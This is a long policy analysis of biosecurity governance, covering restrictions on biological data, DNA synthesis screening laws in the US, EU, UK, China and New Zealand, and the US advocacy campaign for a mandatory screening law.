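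Theft and hazardous use are separate problems. A hospital's database of patients' DNA is worth stealing because it could expose private information or help a foreign competitor, but it would be of little use to someone designing a virus. Measurements of how a virus evades immunity would be more useful to that person, and may already be on a public website. The bill would help protect the hospital's database, but it wouldn't restrict data that is already public, or stop an authorised user from training a hazardous model on data that CISA had protected perfectly from theft. The BDL proposal addresses misuse by authorised users, and some of its controls, such as access logs and hardware keys, would also make theft harder.

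Congress is also considering how to make more data available. NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* describes the Web of Biological Data Act, which would give researchers a single point of entry to federal biological data while keeping it from the Chinese government. The entry point would be a convenient place to apply data levels if Congress adopted them, but without them it could make sensitive pathogen data easier to find.

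### Open science and its limits

The strongest evidence for sharing data openly comes from COVID-19. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that much of the data the companies relied on, including measurements of how the virus enters human cells, might have been in BDL-3 or BDL-4, and even the genome would have been in BDL-1.

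Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be, and a panel of experts might have spent weeks deciding. The restrictions could instead lift automatically when doctors confirm that a new virus is spreading between people. The exception would be permanent for any data published under it, but that drawback seems acceptable during an outbreak, when the virus is already circulating and vaccines are certainly needed.

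Access controls could help or hurt scientists in poorer countries. A laboratory that can't afford the computers to run a large model may get more use from a free hosted version than from one it can download. But its scientists may also find it harder to pass the host's checks, which tend to favour well-known institutions. Trusted research environments are expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that usage fees could support their running costs. A fee that a large American university can easily afford could exclude a public-health laboratory in a country where the next outbreak begins. Giving such laboratories free access, and having a person review cases that automated checks reject, would solve much of this problem.

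Not all biological data is openly available today. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes US data as highly siloed and difficult to combine, and many scientists already apply for access to human genomes. Common standards could make sensitive data easier for approved scientists to use. Bloomfield and colleagues add that if the most sensitive data were controlled, developers would have less reason to worry about publishing their models. On this view, restricting a small amount of data is a way to keep most models open.

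The case for restriction is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible and the data has few uses outside specialist research. It is therefore much stronger for controls on BDL-4 data than for requiring registration for data on every plant virus. Experiments could narrow the disagreement by testing whether models trained without a type of data are less capable of hazardous tasks. If they were just as capable, there would be no good reason to restrict that data. A large and lasting difference would make the delay to legitimate scientists easier to justify.

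Even well-chosen restrictions would fail if they applied in only one country, because a laboratory elsewhere could make the same measurements and publish them for any model developer to download. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

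## How the EU, UK, China and New Zealand approach the problem

Many laboratories order DNA from abroad, so the effectiveness of one country's rules depends partly on the rules elsewhere. The European Union has proposed compulsory checks on people who buy dangerous sequences, while the UK relies on voluntary guidance. China has strict laws on biological research and laboratories, and New Zealand mainly controls what crosses its border. In December 2026, none of the four seemed to have a law in force that clearly required every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

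### The EU's proposed Biotech Act

Most of the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) is meant to help biotechnology companies, for example through faster clinical trials and easier access to investment. One chapter deals with misuse. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, argues that differing or missing national rules on screening raise suppliers' costs and put careful suppliers at a disadvantage. As an EU regulation, the Act would apply directly in all 27 member states.

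The chapter applies to "biotechnology products of concern" listed in an annex. The Commission gives the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens as an example. Only people with a "legitimate need" could obtain, bring in or use these products. The same condition applies to buyers outside the EU, whereas S. 3741, the US Senate bill, doesn't seem to cover exports. The Commission could later add products to the annex or change its thresholds without a new law.

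For each sale, the seller would have to:

- check who the customer is and which institution they belong to
- ask what the product is for and judge whether the need is legitimate
- record the sale and keep the record for three years
- refuse a suspicious order, and report it within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious.

A customer can show a legitimate need with publications, biosafety approvals or evidence of suitable facilities. If the seller has checked the same customer in the past five years, it doesn't have to check again unless the order is unusual for that customer. For example, a university laboratory that regularly buys parts of an influenza virus wouldn't have to show a legitimate need for every order. The chapter also lists warning signs, such as delivery to a home address, cash payment for an expensive item, or a stated use that doesn't fit the customer's job.

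Similar duties apply to people who aren't businesses. A scientist who mails a listed gene to a friend at another university would have to check that the friend needs it, but she could give it to a colleague with the same employer without checking.

Suppliers would probably have to compare every order with a database of hazards, because they can't otherwise know which orders contain a listed product, but the chapter's articles don't explicitly require this. The text also sets no standard for the screening software. The Commission "may" publish guidance on what counts as a sequence of concern, whereas under the new US purchasing policy a federal agency verifies and tests the software.

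Benchtop synthesizers sold in the EU would need a built-in mechanism that screens for sequences of concern. Manufacturers could not store the hazard database on the machine in a form that users could read or extract, since that would give them a list of dangerous sequences. The US policy requires the machine to refuse a flagged job, but the article doesn't. The article also doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own.

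Each member state would appoint an inspection authority with powers to demand records, visit premises and make test purchases, including online. States could fine a seller up to 5% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a supplier with a turnover above €15 million, the maximum fine would be more than €750,000, so the EU limit would deter large companies better than the Senate bill's fixed maximum of $750,000. Because 5% is only a ceiling, one country could set much lower fines than its neighbours. It could also inspect less often. Either would give careless suppliers a reason to move there.

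### The EU's provision on biological AI models

The proposal would also create an Advisory Group on Biosecurity with up to 25 independent experts. One of its tasks would be to monitor the biological capabilities and risks of AI models, which could include models that the EU AI Act doesn't cover. Training Evo 2, the Arc Institute's large DNA model, took about a fifth of the computation at which the act presumes systemic risk.

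If the group had reasonable grounds to suspect that such a model posed a "biological systemic risk", it would send an alert to the Commission and the member states. Half of its members could also send an alert on their own initiative. The alert would name a contact at the developer and set out the facts. For a model that the AI Act does cover, the group would instead inform the act's scientific panel.

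The Commission and the member states would then have to take "appropriate measures". The chapter doesn't say what these are, and it gives officials no new power to make a developer test a model, restrict access to it or withdraw it. The article on these measures also refers to the wrong paragraph, one about dialogue between scientists and industry. So the proposal would give the EU a way to notice a dangerous biological model, but officials would have to rely on other laws or write a new one to do anything more.

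### Slow progress in Brussels

The Commission published the proposal on 16 December 2025 without a formal impact assessment because it considered the matter too urgent to wait for one. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* partly fills that gap, although it came after the Commission had chosen compulsory rules. It compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and public purchasing, and compulsory rules, and describes itself as the first such analysis at European level to quantify the options.

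Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve the text. Health ministers held their first policy debate on the regulation on 16 June 2026. The Council's presidency had circulated a background note for the debate, the Council of the EU's *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026). The same day, ministers agreed a position on a companion directive about genetically modified microbes and organ transplants, which some reports could lead readers to confuse with the regulation. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* (2026), most ministers wanted faster procedures, simpler rules and better access to funding, along with high safety standards. Work on the regulation then passed to the Irish presidency.

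In the European Parliament, the public health and industry committees share the lead on the Biotech Act. The environment committee issued the first opinion, and EU Reporter's *ENVI opinion signals early resistance to Biotech Act SPC extension* describes a dispute over longer intellectual-property protection for some new medicines. Members have proposed at least 857 amendments to the draft report, judging by the numbering in the Parliament's *Amendments 603*.

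By December 2026, neither the full Parliament nor the Council seemed to have adopted a position on the regulation. The main arguments are about medicines and money, so the screening rules may not be very controversial, but they will have to wait until those arguments are settled.

### The UK's voluntary guidance

In 2024, the UK government published the *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which is voluntary and applies to everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA and RNA in the country. Including users is sensible because a university can choose to buy only from suppliers that follow the guidance.

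The guidance implements part of the 2023 UK Biological Security Strategy, in which the government promised to prevent the misuse of engineering biology (designing and altering living things) and to agree a "proportionate approach" with those who work in the field. The guidance calls for action at several points as scientists design, build and test something new. Scientists order DNA between the design and build stages.

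A Homeland Security Newswire summary of a stocktake by the Council on Strategic Risks, a US research organisation, describes the strategy's approach as "deterrence-by-denial". This means discouraging attackers by making an attack unlikely to succeed, rather than by threatening to punish them afterwards. Voluntary screening fits that approach badly because it denies material only to attackers who order from a supplier that screens.

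The UK's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 lists dangerous pathogens and toxins, and people who handle related synthetic DNA must comply with it, according to a RAND Europe survey for the government. The act is mainly about keeping listed material secure, and it doesn't require suppliers to screen every order for that material.

The survey asked users of synthetic DNA about screening policy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience made the economic case for going further in a cost-benefit analysis of screening, which it published in December 2025 and presented to the science department and its advisers a month later. The minister Lord Vallance confirmed the meeting in a written answer of 11 February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), and called the existing guidance voluntary. None of this commits the government to legislate, and it did not seem to have published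 a screening bill by December.

The EU may act first. If its proposal passes, a British company that sells to customers in France will have to carry out the EU's checks on those orders, whatever the UK Parliament decides.

### China's binding laws and its AI guidance

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, covers threats ranging from epidemics and invasive species to biological weapons. It sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk research, and they must get official approval or register the project, depending on the risk. They must also assess the dangers and prepare an emergency plan. Unlike the US research policy, the law applies regardless of who funds the research.

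China's closest provision to DNA screening requires buyers of certain equipment and "special biological agents" to register their purchases so that officials can trace them. Private individuals may not buy or own these items. If the official control list includes benchtop synthesizers or dangerous sequences, this rule on buyers is stricter than any in the United States. Otherwise, it doesn't cover ordinary DNA orders.

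China also classifies microbes by the harm they can do, and scientists may work with the most dangerous ones only in high-containment laboratories and with approval. Individuals may not set up a laboratory for pathogens. In December 2023, China introduced general rules on research ethics, which require institutions in sensitive fields to have an ethics committee. Some projects, including attempts to synthesise new species that could seriously affect human health or the environment, need a second review by outside experts.

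Under these laws, prohibited biotechnology research carries a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times the illegal gains if those exceed 1 million yuan, and officials can ban the people responsible from the field for life. However, none of these rules clearly requires DNA suppliers to compare each order with a database of hazards and check the customer. This gap also matters abroad because China has about a third of the world's DNA synthesis providers.

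A Chinese standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* as guidance in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The framework separates flaws in AI technology from risks in how people use it, and puts biological misuse in the second group, together with nuclear, chemical and missile weapons. It warns that extremists could use a model to gain knowledge that existing controls keep from them, and asks developers to remove sensitive data on such weapons from training sets. It sets no threshold like Anthropic's CB-1, at which a model needs particular safeguards.

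Since August 2023, binding rules in China have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to prevent content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism. This presumably covers instructions for making a weapon. But content rules are poorly suited to biological models that output protein sequences, because an official couldn't tell what a protein does by reading its sequence.

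### New Zealand and the limits of a border

Hopkins lists New Zealand, the UK and the EU among the places with screening initiatives. New Zealand's main laws in this area, though, deal with organisms and imports. According to the New Zealand government's *Joint ministers meeting on gene technology regulator*, the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act covers any organism that wasn't in the country before 1998, including every genetically modified one, and the Biosecurity Act controls imports that could bring in pests or disease. The environmental regulator assesses new organisms. The Ministry for Primary Industries approves biological imports and inspects containment facilities (Ministry for the Environment, 2023).

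New Zealand's import rules treat DNA differently depending on whether it arrives inside a living organism. The University of Auckland's *Import decision guide* (2026) tells the university's scientists how to bring in plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. A plasmid that arrives as pure DNA can qualify for a general import category, but one that arrives inside living *E. coli* bacteria can't, because the bacteria would count as genetically modified. This distinction makes sense for a law meant to protect farms and forests from invasive organisms. But it depends on the form of the shipment and not on what the sequence does, so it doesn't distinguish pure DNA from a dangerous virus from any other pure DNA.

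Mistakes can still be serious for the importer. The guide warns of strict liability offences under the Biosecurity Act, which a person can commit without intending to break the law.

An import rule could take the sequence into account, as Australia's does. A buyer needs a permit for synthetic DNA or RNA that matches a sequence from a microorganism or infectious agent, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Importing nucleic acid*, but not for synthetic material that matches a sequence from most multicellular organisms. The gene for green fluorescent protein, which comes from a jellyfish, could therefore enter without a permit, while a gene from an influenza virus would need one.

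A country with few DNA suppliers of its own could also make proof of screening a condition of the permit. New Zealand is a small market, so a foreign company might stop shipping there rather than set up a special check. The government could avoid this by accepting suppliers that the United States or the EU had already certified.

Such a permit depends on an honest declaration, because customs officers can't see what a sequence encodes and testing every tube would be slow and expensive. An import rule would probably work better for benchtop synthesizers, which are harder to hide and which a small country mostly has to buy from abroad. The government could ban imports of machines without built-in screening, but it would have to act before many of them arrived.

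### The four approaches compared

| | Control point | Binding force | Coverage | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Sale of listed products; benchtop synthesizers; monitoring of biological AI models | Proposed regulation, not yet law | Sellers to EU customers, users in the EU and exports to buyers elsewhere | Set by each member state, with fines up to 5% of turnover |
| **UK** | DNA orders | Voluntary guidance, beside binding law on listed pathogens and toxins | All users and suppliers operating in the UK | None for ignoring the guidance |
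| **China** | Research projects, laboratories and purchases of listed items; AI training data | Binding law, except for the AI framework | Research in China, however funded | Fines up to 10 million yuan or a multiple of illegal gains; bans from the field |
| **New Zealand** | Imports and work with new organisms | Binding law | Biological goods at the border; all genetically modified organisms | Offences under the Biosecurity Act, some without any need to prove intent |

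### An order that crosses a border

Suppose the EU's proposal took effect as the Commission wrote it, and a man in Belgium with no scientific job tried to buy a gene from a listed pathogen. A Belgian supplier would ask for his institution and purpose, refuse the order and report him within 24 hours. But he could order the gene from a website in a country with no screening rules, paying by card and giving his home address.

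EU law still formally applies. The foreign company is selling to a customer in the EU, so it has the same duties as the Belgian one, and the man also breaks the law if he brings in the gene without a legitimate need. But the company has no office or assets in Europe. It checks nothing, keeps no record and ships the gene in an envelope labelled as a laboratory reagent.

The Belgian authorities have two chances to stop him. Their inspectors could have made a test purchase from the same website, found that it doesn't screen and warned customs to look out for its parcels. Or a customs officer could notice that a laboratory reagent is going to a flat. The proposal requires training for customs staff, which would help a little. If the parcel gets through, the authorities won't know about the order.

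If instead a buyer in the country without rules orders the same gene from the Belgian supplier, the supplier should refuse, because the proposal also requires buyers outside the EU to have a legitimate need. (The article that sets out the checks mentions only sales "on the Union market", which a supplier might use as an excuse to skip them for exports. Parliament or the Council could fix this with a few words.) Countries with strict rules can therefore do a lot to stop their own companies from supplying dangerous sequences to anyone in the world, but much less to stop foreign companies from supplying their residents.

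### Could the US market spread screening?

Hopkins argues that the US market could offer a way round this problem without a treaty, because foreign suppliers might screen to keep their American customers. Trade has spread other rules this way; carmakers, for instance, often build to the standards of their largest market.

The argument depends first on a US rule that covers enough customers. NSTM-6 covers only buyers with federal life-sciences funding, and the broader bill, S. 3741, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

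The supplier must also gain more from American sales than it spends on screening. Suppose a foreign company sells 100,000 genes a year, makes $10 on each and would pay $4 to screen one. Its decision depends on how many of its customers are American and which orders the US rule covers.

| American share of sales | US rule covers only orders from Americans | US rule covers all the supplier's orders worldwide |
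|---|---|---|
| 20% | Screens 20,000 orders | Leaves the US market and screens none |
| 60% | Screens 60,000 orders, or all of them if that is simpler | Screens all 100,000 |

Under the narrower rule, screening American orders is always profitable, because the company spends $4 to keep $10 on each one. But it has no reason to screen its other orders unless running two systems is a nuisance. If 60% of its orders are American, leaving the other 40,000 unscreened saves $160,000 a year, which might not justify running two systems. If 20% are American, it saves $320,000. Under the wider rule, the company must spend $400,000 to keep its American sales, which is profitable only if they make up more than 40% of its orders. A company below that share would leave the American market, and the United States would have less screening than under the narrower rule.

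This is the main weakness in the argument, because the existing US texts seem to be the narrower kind. Under them, DNA sold to American buyers would be screened, but a buyer who worries US biosecurity officials may be in another country and order from a supplier there.

Cheaper screening would help a great deal. If the cost fell from $4 to $1 an order, the company would accept the wider rule with an American share of just over 10%. Hopkins recommends expanding the US industry that screens orders for suppliers, which could lower the cost for small firms. But some foreign companies may not want to send their customers' designs to an American firm, and the Chinese government might not let companies in China do so.

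A second large market would also help. If the EU adopted its proposal and accepted the same proof of screening, a supplier with 20% of its sales in the United States and 25% in Europe would pass the 40% mark. Hopkins also recommends aligning US requirements with international standards, which would make mutual acceptance easier.

Some suppliers already behave as the argument predicts. GenScript, which manufactures in China and sells worldwide, belongs to the industry consortium whose members screen their orders. But it joined voluntarily, so its membership is only weak evidence of what a US law would do. Better evidence would be how many foreign suppliers start screening, and for which customers, as the US purchasing policy takes effect during 2027.

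The United States can't use access to its market to influence a supplier that doesn't sell there. The supplier may serve only its own country, or it may have lost its American customers for other reasons. The BIOSECURE Act, which Congress passed in December 2025, restricts federal spending on products from biotechnology companies that the government lists as security concerns. A Chinese company that expects to be listed has less reason to follow American screening rules, so the act weakens the incentive that market access would otherwise provide.

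If most exporters did screen, customers they refused might turn to the suppliers that didn't. Large exporters probably handle most international orders, so the market could still make it harder for an attacker to find a willing supplier. But it can't close the gap completely, so governments would need to regulate the remaining suppliers in their own countries. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian et al., 2026) argues that states which have joined the convention already have a duty to do so.

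## The campaign for a US screening law

Whether the US market can spread screening abroad depends partly on whether Congress passes a law that covers more than federally funded buyers. Think tanks, universities, DNA suppliers and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have pressed for such a law since about 2022. Congress has not yet passed one, but many of the measures they wanted are now in the November purchasing policy or in bills before Congress. It is hard to tell how much their campaign contributed to this.

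### From think-tank papers to a Senate bill

In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that officials focus on the point where customers order synthetic DNA, but Hopkins counts only three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, compared with 18 from 2022 to early 2026. The 18 include letters, reports and announcements, so the count is a better measure of attention than of results. Five were bills, and none had become law by mid-November 2026.

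In October 2022 Representative Anna Eshoo urged the White House to deal with the biosecurity risks of AI. The following July she and Senator Ed Markey proposed a bill to make screening compulsory, and Senators John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd introduced a separate bipartisan bill. According to Franz, Hickenlooper and Budd's bill became part of a Senate package on pandemic preparedness, but neither bill passed.

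On 10 April 2024 Representative Julia Brownley led a letter from five Democrats and five Republicans that urged the White House to make screening standards mandatory (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Its footnotes cite the suppliers' own consortium, a free screening tool and a *Vox* article that called for closing the gene synthesis "loophole" (Office of Rep. Julia Brownley, 2024). The lawmakers were therefore drawing on a case that companies, non-profit groups and journalists had already made. The White House published its framework 19 days later, but the letter can't have prompted it, because President Biden had ordered the framework six months earlier.

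The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) published a paper on gene synthesis in April 2024 and gave the idea more official weight by supporting screening in its final report a year later. Some of its commissioners are members of Congress and can introduce the commission's ideas as bills. Three did so in September 2026 with two bills on protecting biotechnology data and infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*.

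President Trump's order to replace that framework gave advocates a new chance to influence the policy, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent OSTP detailed recommendations on 9 July 2025.

Advocates were also ready when Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 on 29 January 2026. The day before, ARI had published a defence of compulsory screening, written with a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. ARI endorsed the bill the day it was introduced. *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, the press release by Rocco, misdates the bill to 2025, which may be a slip or may come from a draft ARI had seen the year before. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the bill on 5 February. NTI also endorsed it, saying it "aligns closely" with NTI's own recommendations to Congress.

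### The open letter of June 2026

Late on 3 June 2026, two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress (IFP), released an open letter to legislators. Fortune (2026) describes FAI as conservative-leaning and IFP as nonpartisan.

The signatories of the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) want a law that makes suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and makers of synthesis machines, check each request for sequences of concern and verify the customer. They also want suppliers to record orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the first check, even if it was ordered in pieces that looked harmless individually. This goes further than the Senate bill, S. 3741, which doesn't explicitly require such records. The signatories applaud "the legislative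 efforts currently underway" but name no bill, so people could sign without accepting every clause of one.

The signatories write that AI systems are improving quickly, but that the evidence on present threats is "genuinely mixed" and the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This careful wording probably helps explain why Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, signed the same letter as Sam Altman of OpenAI.

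FAI's copy has 68 names, one fewer than NSCEB counted. Nine of the signatories work for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Eight are from three DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM. The scientists include David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design, and the bioengineers Drew Endy and Kevin Esvelt. The security figures include Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, and Christine Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army who now runs NTI.

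The list only partly represents the DNA industry. ARI and AEI's January paper names four companies that control much of the market for bulk DNA: Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher. Of the four, only Twist had people sign, though IDT supports the Senate bill separately.

The organisers promoted the letter professionally. One signatory mentions in Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) that the *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive. The biotechnology trade publication GEN ran the full text in *Open Letter* (2026), with an introduction calling screening both "pro-AI and pro-safety". In a copy of that article on another website, its author, Hutcheson, discloses that she is a media consultant working with the two organisers. GEN's page doesn't include that disclosure.

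Josh Wentzel of FAI told the Indian newspaper Mint that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", and pointed out that the DNA industry had asked for it. Advocates expected Congress to act more readily once it saw that the companies it would regulate supported the proposal.

### The September hearing and the November policy

Congress showed interest in September, though mostly in biotechnology as a whole. On 9 September Brian Babin, chair of the House science committee, and Rich McCormick, chair of its oversight subcommittee, wrote to the heads of the Department of Energy, NIH and the National Science Foundation. They asked about security gaps, whether the agencies had carried out NSCEB's recommendations, and what new powers or money the agencies needed, according to the National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research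 and Security* (2026).

McCormick's subcommittee held a hearing a week later. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026) lists three witnesses, none of them from a DNA supplier. They were Anemone Franz of AEI, who had helped write the January paper; Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whose health security centre had praised the Senate bill; and Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford.

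Advocates of a mandate therefore had a good opportunity to make their case, but the committee they addressed has its own, softer bill, H.R. 3029, of which McCormick is a sponsor. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents the bill as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation", through voluntary standards. Members who want to support screening can vote for it without backing a mandate. However, common standards could also make a later mandate easier to write.

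The White House issued its purchasing policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November. Advocates welcomed it but kept asking for a law. A week later, NTI argued in its response that the text Congress needs "has already been written" in the two bills that would make screening compulsory. The June signatories had wanted action "this session", but NTI was now looking to the next Congress.

Endy and Esvelt, who gave *Science* qualified praise for NSTM-6, had both signed the June letter. The third expert in 王's summary was Gronvall. Their criticisms show that they don't just repeat the campaign's arguments, but a reader who sees the same experts in a news story, a letter and a hearing could easily count them more than once.

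### How advocates make the case

Much of the campaign's work is giving officials material they can use. In ARI's recommendations, Weathers names two existing laws on dangerous pathogens and toxins that Congress could clarify to cover DNA suppliers, suggests which part of NIST could accredit auditors, and sets dates for each step. ARI's briefing for lawmakers covers the political history in two pages. The Johns Hopkins centre sent comments when the White House asked for views on its AI Action Plan in March 2025. Opinion articles reach people who don't read technical submissions. Those by company chief executives, such as Gammack's in *The Scientist*, also show that industry is willing to accept a screening law.

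Supporters of a screening law make different arguments to different audiences. Writing to the Trump White House, Weathers praised an order that "puts America First", called independent testing "market-driven", and presented a new law as a way to secure the administration's "lasting impact". In ARI's press release on the Senate bill, the group's president, Brad Carson, warned about people using AI to help design deadly pathogens. Franz's article for AEI is mainly about protecting American companies from careless competitors, including Chinese ones.

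The same law could serve all three purposes, but its best details depend on which purpose matters most. Someone who mainly wants to beat Chinese suppliers may not want American companies to warn those suppliers about a suspicious customer, even though the customer might try them next. Hopkins says that distrust between the two countries can already discourage such warnings.

Claims can also become less accurate as they pass from one document to another. In their January paper, *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) give the United States 55% of the world DNA synthesis market, and Franz repeated the figure in her article. The page they link to gives 54.61% for North America. Hopkins puts the US share of purchases at around 30% to 40%. The American market is still the largest, but a smaller share would weaken the argument that foreign suppliers will screen to keep their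 American customers.

### What each group gains and risks

A screening law would stop suppliers that already screen from losing sales to rivals that don't. This disadvantage is growing. Weathers notes that the price of synthesis is falling fast, so screening takes up a growing share of costs. If it costs $4 to screen a gene, that is 4% of the price of a $100 gene but 20% of the price of a $20 one. Suppliers also worry about their reputation. Industry representatives told Hovde and colleagues that even a near miss could damage every company if the public blamed synthetic DNA.

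In return, suppliers would accept audits and fines, and perhaps lose business to foreign competitors. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that a national mandate may send customers to cheaper suppliers abroad that don't have to screen. S. 3741 reduces this risk by covering foreign companies that sell to Americans. Extending the law to exports, as NTI wants, would do the most for security abroad, but it could also cost American suppliers the most, because they would have to screen foreign customers who could buy from a local rival instead.

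Companies that sell screening software, such as Aclid, whose founder signed the letter, would gain customers. Researchers with newer methods told Hovde and colleagues that uncertainty about future rules makes it hard to raise money. The software companies also risk losing business if NIST finds their products inadequate or suppliers choose a free tool.

AI companies have the least to lose from a screening law. None of the bills would require anything of them, and screening DNA orders could stop some people whom a chatbot had wrongly helped. Their leaders also get credit for asking for regulation. Their one risk is that linking AI to biological weapons strengthens the case for regulating AI too.

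Scientists would get clearer rules but might wait longer for some orders. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest difficulty with screening was not knowing what counts as adequate. Hovde and colleagues propose exempting people already registered to work with the most dangerous pathogens. This would save time, but it would mean trusting the people best able to misuse the material. Mint notes that investigators traced the 2001 anthrax letters to a microbiologist from the Army's biodefence laboratory. Faster approval for registered scientists, with a record of every order, would be safer than an exemption.

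A screening law would give think tanks and former security officials a rare concrete achievement in a divided Congress. If it turned out to be weak, they would have used up much of their credibility getting it passed, and Congress might consider the problem solved.

### How closely policy matches one group's proposals

ARI's July 2025 recommendations are a useful test of its influence because they are specific and came before both NSTM-6 and the Senate bill. The table lists ten that are concrete enough to check.

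| ARI's recommendation | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of suppliers, to replace self-attestation | Yes | Yes |
| Screening of sequences from 50 nucleotides, by October 2025 | Yes, but in full only from October 2027 | Left to the Commerce Department |
| One list of sequences of concern for all suppliers | Yes | Yes |
| Rules for funded institutions as a whole | Yes, with penalties | Partly: no fines for buyers |
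| Coverage of federal funding outside the life sciences | No | Yes |
| Coverage of suppliers' private customers | No | Yes |
| A way to detect orders split among suppliers | Partly: only flagged orders reach the authorities | Yes |
| Built-in safeguards for benchtop synthesizers | Yes | Partly: covers the makers, leaves details to Commerce |
| A review every two years | No: every four years | Yes |
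| Dedicated money for NIST | No | No |

Nine of the ten appear at least partly in one text or the other. The tenth, money for NIST, is in H.R. 3029, which would set aside part of the agency's existing budget. ARI recommended much the same thing, but the bill was already before Congress in April 2025, so if there was any borrowing, ARI borrowed from the bill.

Several other matches have older sources. The 2024 framework had already scheduled the move to 50 nucleotides. President Trump's order of May 2025 called for "verifiable" screening and set penalties for whole institutions, which Weathers praised but did not propose. He presents the two-year review as a continuation of earlier practice. NTI also found that the Senate bill matched its own recommendations, so the two groups can't both take full credit for clauses they both recommended.

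A little probability shows how weak this kind of evidence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that ARI influenced a text. A popular measure might appear in it 90% of the time if ARI had influence and 80% of the time if it didn't. Finding the measure there raises our estimate only slightly:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

An unusual measure would be stronger evidence of ARI's influence. If it would appear 30% of the time with that influence and only 5% of the time without it, finding it would raise the estimate to about 86%.

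ARI's more distinctive idea was a market in which accredited private firms would compete to test suppliers, whereas NSTM-6 gives the testing of screeners and suppliers to NIST. Of the provisions in the table, the coverage of federal funding outside the life sciences is probably the best candidate for a new idea, since neither the 2024 framework nor NSTM-6 includes it. But a broad purchasing rule wasn't new, because Franz's summary of the 2023 Eshoo-Markey bill mentions a requirement that federal agencies buy only from verified suppliers.

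Stronger evidence would be a dated draft, a record of a meeting, or an official's account of where a clause came from. Some of this evidence may never become public, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress. This doesn't mean that ARI had no effect. Advocates can keep an idea under discussion, or persuade a senator that it is safe to support, without changing a bill's wording.

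### Would large suppliers write the rules?

Regulatory capture is a particular concern because large suppliers helped build the voluntary system and now support the law. James Diggans of Twist, who signed the letter, chairs the board of the suppliers' consortium. Hopkins notes that large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones.

Hovde and colleagues find the concern "largely unpersuasive". They argue that the four big suppliers compete fiercely, and that economies of scale in manufacturing, rather than the cost of screening, keep newcomers out of the bulk market. Dozens of smaller companies specialise in long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost. Several screening tools are free. A start-up that designs each order with its customer already knows what the DNA is for, so the government could accept simple paperwork as proof.

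This reply works well for specialist companies but less well for a small supplier of ordinary DNA, which competes on price. Even with free software, a supplier must pay a skilled person to review flagged orders, and the paper itself says this can cost more than the software. The paper's evidence of wide industry support is also weak because, according to a footnote, it comes from interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken out for a law.

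The paper also argues that a mandate would add little burden because many suppliers already screen for federally funded customers. If so, the mandate would add little protection at those suppliers either. Most of the benefit would have to come from the roughly 20% of orders that experts think go unscreened, and the companies that fill those orders would face a real new cost.

Capture is therefore possible but avoidable, depending on how officials write the detailed rules. Hopkins recommends public NIST standards and a larger choice of outside screening services, so that small suppliers don't need to build their own systems. Officials could also help by publishing companies' comments on the rules and explaining any rule that only large suppliers could easily meet.

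### Do AI companies pass on the burden?

The June letter cites AI progress as the reason for urgency, but its proposal contains no requirements for AI companies. DNA suppliers and their customers would pay for the safeguard. The AI executives' signatures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because it is easier to support a rule that applies to another industry.

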